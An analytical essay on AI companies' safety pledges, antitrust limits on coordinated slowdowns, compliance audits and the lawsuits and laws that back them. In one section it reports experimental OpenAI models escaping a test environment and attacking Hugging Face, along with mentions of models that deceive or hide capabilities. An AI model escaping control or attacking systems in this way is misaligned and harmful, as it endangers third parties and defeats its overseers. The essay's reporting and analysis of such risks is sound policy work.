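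By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading companies were asking for help with slowing down. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 people had signed a statement arguing that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI deliberately. In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to avoid a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

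In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they can check whether it is keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian states. In the assurance game, the agreement would set shared commitments, and the evaluators would give each company evidence about whether the others were keeping them.

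Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. Six days later, paying subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers think a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to the companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

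So the plaintiffs would let a company make the choice that has a payoff of 0 if its rival races, but forbid the agreement that could make that choice safe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) similarly argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition. Lawfare published a proposal for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

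But even the rule of reason may not do much to protect an agreement to slow down. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineering society that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement on how to test models is easier to distinguish from that case than an agreement to release them less often.

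The companies disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both may be right, because a company can bring in evaluators or test its models for longer without asking anyone, but a joint limit on the pace of development requires an agreement. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected the calls for regulation.

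A company might try to assure others without an agreement by announcing what it will do if they act first. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". But the lawsuit cites public replies to Amodei's essay as evidence of coordination, so even an offer made in public could carry some legal risk.

The plaintiffs reasonably worry that companies wanting to avoid expensive competition could describe a cartel as a safety agreement. The leading company has the most to gain from freezing everyone's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

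A narrow exemption could meet much of this objection if it covered only safety measures (not prices or customers), required the companies to publish their agreements, and let a public body end the arrangement. The government would have to be involved, whereas Amodei proposed that it allow the conversations without having to take part.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

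On Murphy's view, the sacrifice required of a company stays fixed, but the number of days it must wait can vary. A company loses more ground by waiting alone than by waiting with everyone else, so waiting 14 days alone might conceivably be as great a sacrifice as waiting 60 days with others. Anthropic would need to show that it is, because 14 days looks like much less than a fair share of a burden that Amodei himself puts at 60 days or more.

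The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is wrong. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85 and maintains that the driver has to stop. If he is right about the danger, the companies can't settle what they owe by dividing up a burden fairly, because each of them is putting other people at risk. Antitrust law wouldn't be an obstacle either, since even the subscribers who are suing accept that each company may slow down on its own.

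## How far unenforced AI commitments have been kept, and what law now backs them

Critics of the September 2026 accord predicted that companies wouldn't keep promises that nobody enforces. The accord is too new to test this, but AI companies have made similar promises since 2023, and several groups have checked whether the companies kept them.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The most detailed check covers the eight commitments that OpenAI, Google and others made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using information from before 2025. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company asks outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses, or has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company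 got a point only if its own public documents showed it met the indicator.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so the scores do not show that the companies broke 47 per cent of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and keep quiet about it, since describing the defences might help a thief. The researchers also ignored press reports and leaks, so a company that published a good policy and then disregarded it could still get the point.

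Some points were easy to earn. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, had the highest average score at 92 per cent, but half the companies didn't make sound or picture models and mostly got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

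Two of the researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. They agreed on the other 76 per cent, but two people giving out points at random at the same average rate would agree about half the time, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to "advance privacy". If two people with a shared scoring guide often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, its customers will find it even harder.

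The pledge's scope was also a problem. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without the pledge ever applying. The version that eight more companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to estimate how the same companies would have behaved if they hadn't signed, perhaps by looking at similar companies that didn't.

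Comparing the signatories with each other doesn't show whether the pledge changed their behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. It seems likelier that companies already doing most of what the pledge required were readier to sign it than that signing early made them more careful. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

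They recommend that future pledges specify what would count as keeping them, fit each company's business, and require regular public reports. These would be clear improvements. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for paying outsiders who report security flaws, without documenting that the scheme covered its AI systems. The new accord's December deadlines are more precise than most of the 2023 text, but its auditors report to company boards, not the public.

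### Grades and abandoned pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more recent evidence. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns how it would keep control of extremely capable AI. This was still the latest edition the institute listed at the start of December.

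Unlike the earlier scores, these grades reflect whether the reviewers thought a company's practices were good enough, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, that several of the reviewers share its concerns, and that only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The four that did not answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, include all three that failed. Their practices may really be worse, but the reviewers also had less information about them.

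Mistral replied that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights. It said that businesses using open models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The point about private decisions is a good one. A hospital can add extra controls to an open model, but a criminal who downloads the same model can remove the controls it came with.

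The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic's change in February was the best known, and some of the other companies have also made their restraint depend on what competitors do. The finding doesn't rely much on the reviewers' grades, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

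Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who served on the panel, goes further and says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The change in wording doesn't show that, because a company that has stopped promising to pause may still pause. But it does mean that anyone who relied on the old promises was relying on something the companies were prepared to give up. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost, and their prediction has held up fairly well.

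Some companies have also missed a deadline that was easy to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had not published a framework in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI issued a draft in time, but Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as mostly placeholders and says the fuller version came six months late. Most of the leading developers met the deadline even though no law enforced it.

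### What "in conjunction with" meant

A promise is harder to check when people can disagree about what its wording requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks its models' dangerous capabilities by level and sets out the safeguards each level requires. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but was "activating the associated safeguards".

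The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of the safeguards its safety framework requires. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires special protection against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

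OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis, since a model that can find security flaws but soon loses track of what it is doing has fewer chances to cause trouble on its own. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. When OpenAI was unsure whether the model had high cyber capability, it assumed the model did. If it had treated autonomy with the same caution, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

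OpenAI also explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the company could have updated the framework before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule seems fair here, because otherwise a company benefits from writing vague commitments and deciding later what they meant.

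Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that the analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear enough and that it counted against OpenAI. She adds that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale. Kant saw a very similar problem in a world without courts, except that here the company had written the disputed text itself.

The argument resumed in July, after experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models it uses internally on a large scale. The escape makes it harder to treat those safeguards as a formality, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed them, because it involved different models.

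A more precise rule doesn't always prevent such arguments. Gallagher describes an xAI policy from August 2025 that barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could at least see that the model had exceeded it and ask why a coding assistant should be allowed to lie more than a chatbot, which is hard to justify.

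Unlike xAI's policy, which used a number, Google's required new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities" or a material improvement in performance. In February 2026 Google updated a version of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Gallagher says that when her group asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said the existing ones applied, then said Google had done additional ones. If it had, Google may have been careful and failed only to publish the proof.

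### California's law on safety frameworks

By the time of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics could cite a law as well as the company's voluntary commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. They must follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about doing so. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

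The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that developers can pick whatever rules they like but must then follow them. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a developer could be fined for running only nine of ten promised tests, even though another could comply by promising and running just two.

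This is an odd result if the aim is to make models safe, but there are arguments for it. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. Publishing frameworks also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare them. These arguments are weaker if companies respond to the law by promising less.

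There is some evidence that companies keep their most demanding promises out of documents the state can enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. One could reply that Anthropic might have cut the detailed policy if the state could have enforced it. Either way, the law gives companies a reason to keep the two kinds of commitment separate.

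OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for California's AI safety law in May 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that under this framework OpenAI will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project pointed out that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

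OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control, so it can't fully replace the missing tiers.

This accusation is stronger than the one from February because anyone can check whether a report contains a number from one to three without interpreting a difficult phrase. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case it could answer the accusation by disclosing them.

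Even if the state proved a violation, the fine might not matter much to OpenAI. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with the company's value at the time, $730 billion. That is like fining someone with $100,000 about 14 cents. Several violations would cost more, and an official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might worry customers even if the fine worried the company little.

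OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Someone who thinks companies need assurance that their rivals will also follow safety norms would welcome the request, since a stronger law would bind OpenAI's competitors too.

The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company might argue that California's SB 53 has now replaced those commitments. This would be a weak argument for dropping external testing, because SB 53 lets a company decide how far to rely on outside testers.

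### Misleading people and endangering them

The US Federal Trade Commission can already pursue companies that misdescribe their products, without a special law on AI. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These are demands for evidence, and the commission could still find that neither company did anything wrong.

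Under the commission's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A false claim that "outside experts test every model before release" could easily count as deceptive, but "We care deeply about safety" probably couldn't, because customers can't clearly tell what it promises.

A deception case enforces honesty about a pledge, not safety. Suppose one company says nothing about testing and releases a model that breaks into clinics' computer systems. A second company promises an outside test, skips it, and releases a model that its staff had good reason to think was harmless, and that proves to be so. The second company has deceived its customers, but the first has done far more to endanger people. Even if the first company stated on its website that it does not test its models, that honesty would not make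 the clinics any safer.

The rule against deception is justified by people's interest in making decisions based on true information, while the safety norm is justified by their interest in not being harmed, including by companies they have never heard of. Deception law therefore helps a hospital manager who bought a model because she believed the company's pledge, but it gives little direct help to a clinic that was never a customer.

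California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public".

The state says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It says the company endangered people by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing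 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If OpenAI had never described its safeguards to anyone, the allegation that it misled people would mostly disappear, but the allegation that it endangered them would remain, since Hugging Face's right not to be attacked doesn't depend on having read a safety policy. The two allegations still overlap in one respect, because California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and those policies could help show which precautions the company itself thought necessary.

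OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other companies lose control of their models just as often, suing only OpenAI may be unfair, but that wouldn't show that OpenAI had been careful.

The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. No court has yet ruled on its allegations. Florida brought a similar case in June, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it too pleads deceptive practices separately from negligence and public nuisance. Lawyers for both states evidently saw that a company can mislead people or endanger them without doing both.

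### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the American pledges, but it is backed by the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code and following it is one way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, which left it free to show compliance by other methods but didn't exempt it from the Act.

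A company that leaves the code still has the legal duties that the code covers. The American pledges of 2023 had no such law behind them. A company that dropped one might still have had a moral duty to test its models, but no regulator could have made it explain how it was meeting that duty.

The possible fines are also much larger. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, which Gallagher reports Anthropic was approaching in early 2026, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Actual fines may be lower, however, and the threat of a fine won't deter anyone if the regulator never investigates.

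The various laws differ most in what happens when a company says less or takes back what it said:

| Law | If the company had pledged nothing | If it openly weakens its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | It must still publish a framework | It has to follow only the new version |
| Deception law | It has given no assurance that could mislead anyone | The old pledge stops mattering once customers know of the change |
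| Public nuisance law | It is still liable for dangers it creates | Its liability stays the same |
| EU AI Act | It must still assess and reduce serious risks | It must show in some other way that it complies |

Deception law gives companies the strongest reason to keep quiet. SB 53 limits this by making silence illegal, but a company can still comply by making modest promises. Only nuisance law and the AI Act base a company's duties on the danger itself, but they require a court or regulator to decide how much care is enough.

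### Whether bad compliance can count against a norm

Evidence that companies broke a pledge can't show that the norm behind it is unjustified. If all 16 companies had admitted to leaving their model weights unguarded, the case for guarding them would be just as good, because thieves could still use the weights to attack hospitals and the companies' negligence would make the danger worse. Evidence about compliance can show whether a pledge is credible, whether its wording is clear and, given a suitable comparison, whether it changes what companies do.

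Cohen and McMahan would accept this division because both separate basic moral principles from the rules that people adopt for their effects. Some of the other philosophers would reject part of it.

Buchanan thinks we should evaluate a norm together with the institution that applies it. On his view, evidence that companies interpret their own thresholds generously could show that "release a model if it passes your own test" is the wrong norm for companies that nobody checks. He seems right about rules of this kind. But the evidence matters only because dangerous releases hurt people, which we know without looking at compliance records.

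A follower of Kant could say that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex reveals a lack of authority as well as bad drafting. If nobody was entitled to decide what the framework required, perhaps OpenAI had no settled requirement to violate. This argument is plausible when honest readers disagree about what a phrase means, but much less plausible when a risk tier is missing or a company fails to publish a framework as promised.

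Hobbes would treat companies' record of keeping their commitments as evidence about whether a company can safely comply. Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, so a fifth has less assurance that others will pause too than it would have had in 2023. On his view, this could excuse the fifth from pausing alone, but only if pausing would ruin it.

If Hume is right that promises bind because people have a practice of keeping them, companies could drop so many pledges that "we commit" in a safety policy would no longer count as a promise. New pledges would then create no new duties, although the duty not to endanger people would remain. The institute's reviewers still treated the abandoned pause pledges as commitments that the companies should have kept, so this hasn't happened yet.
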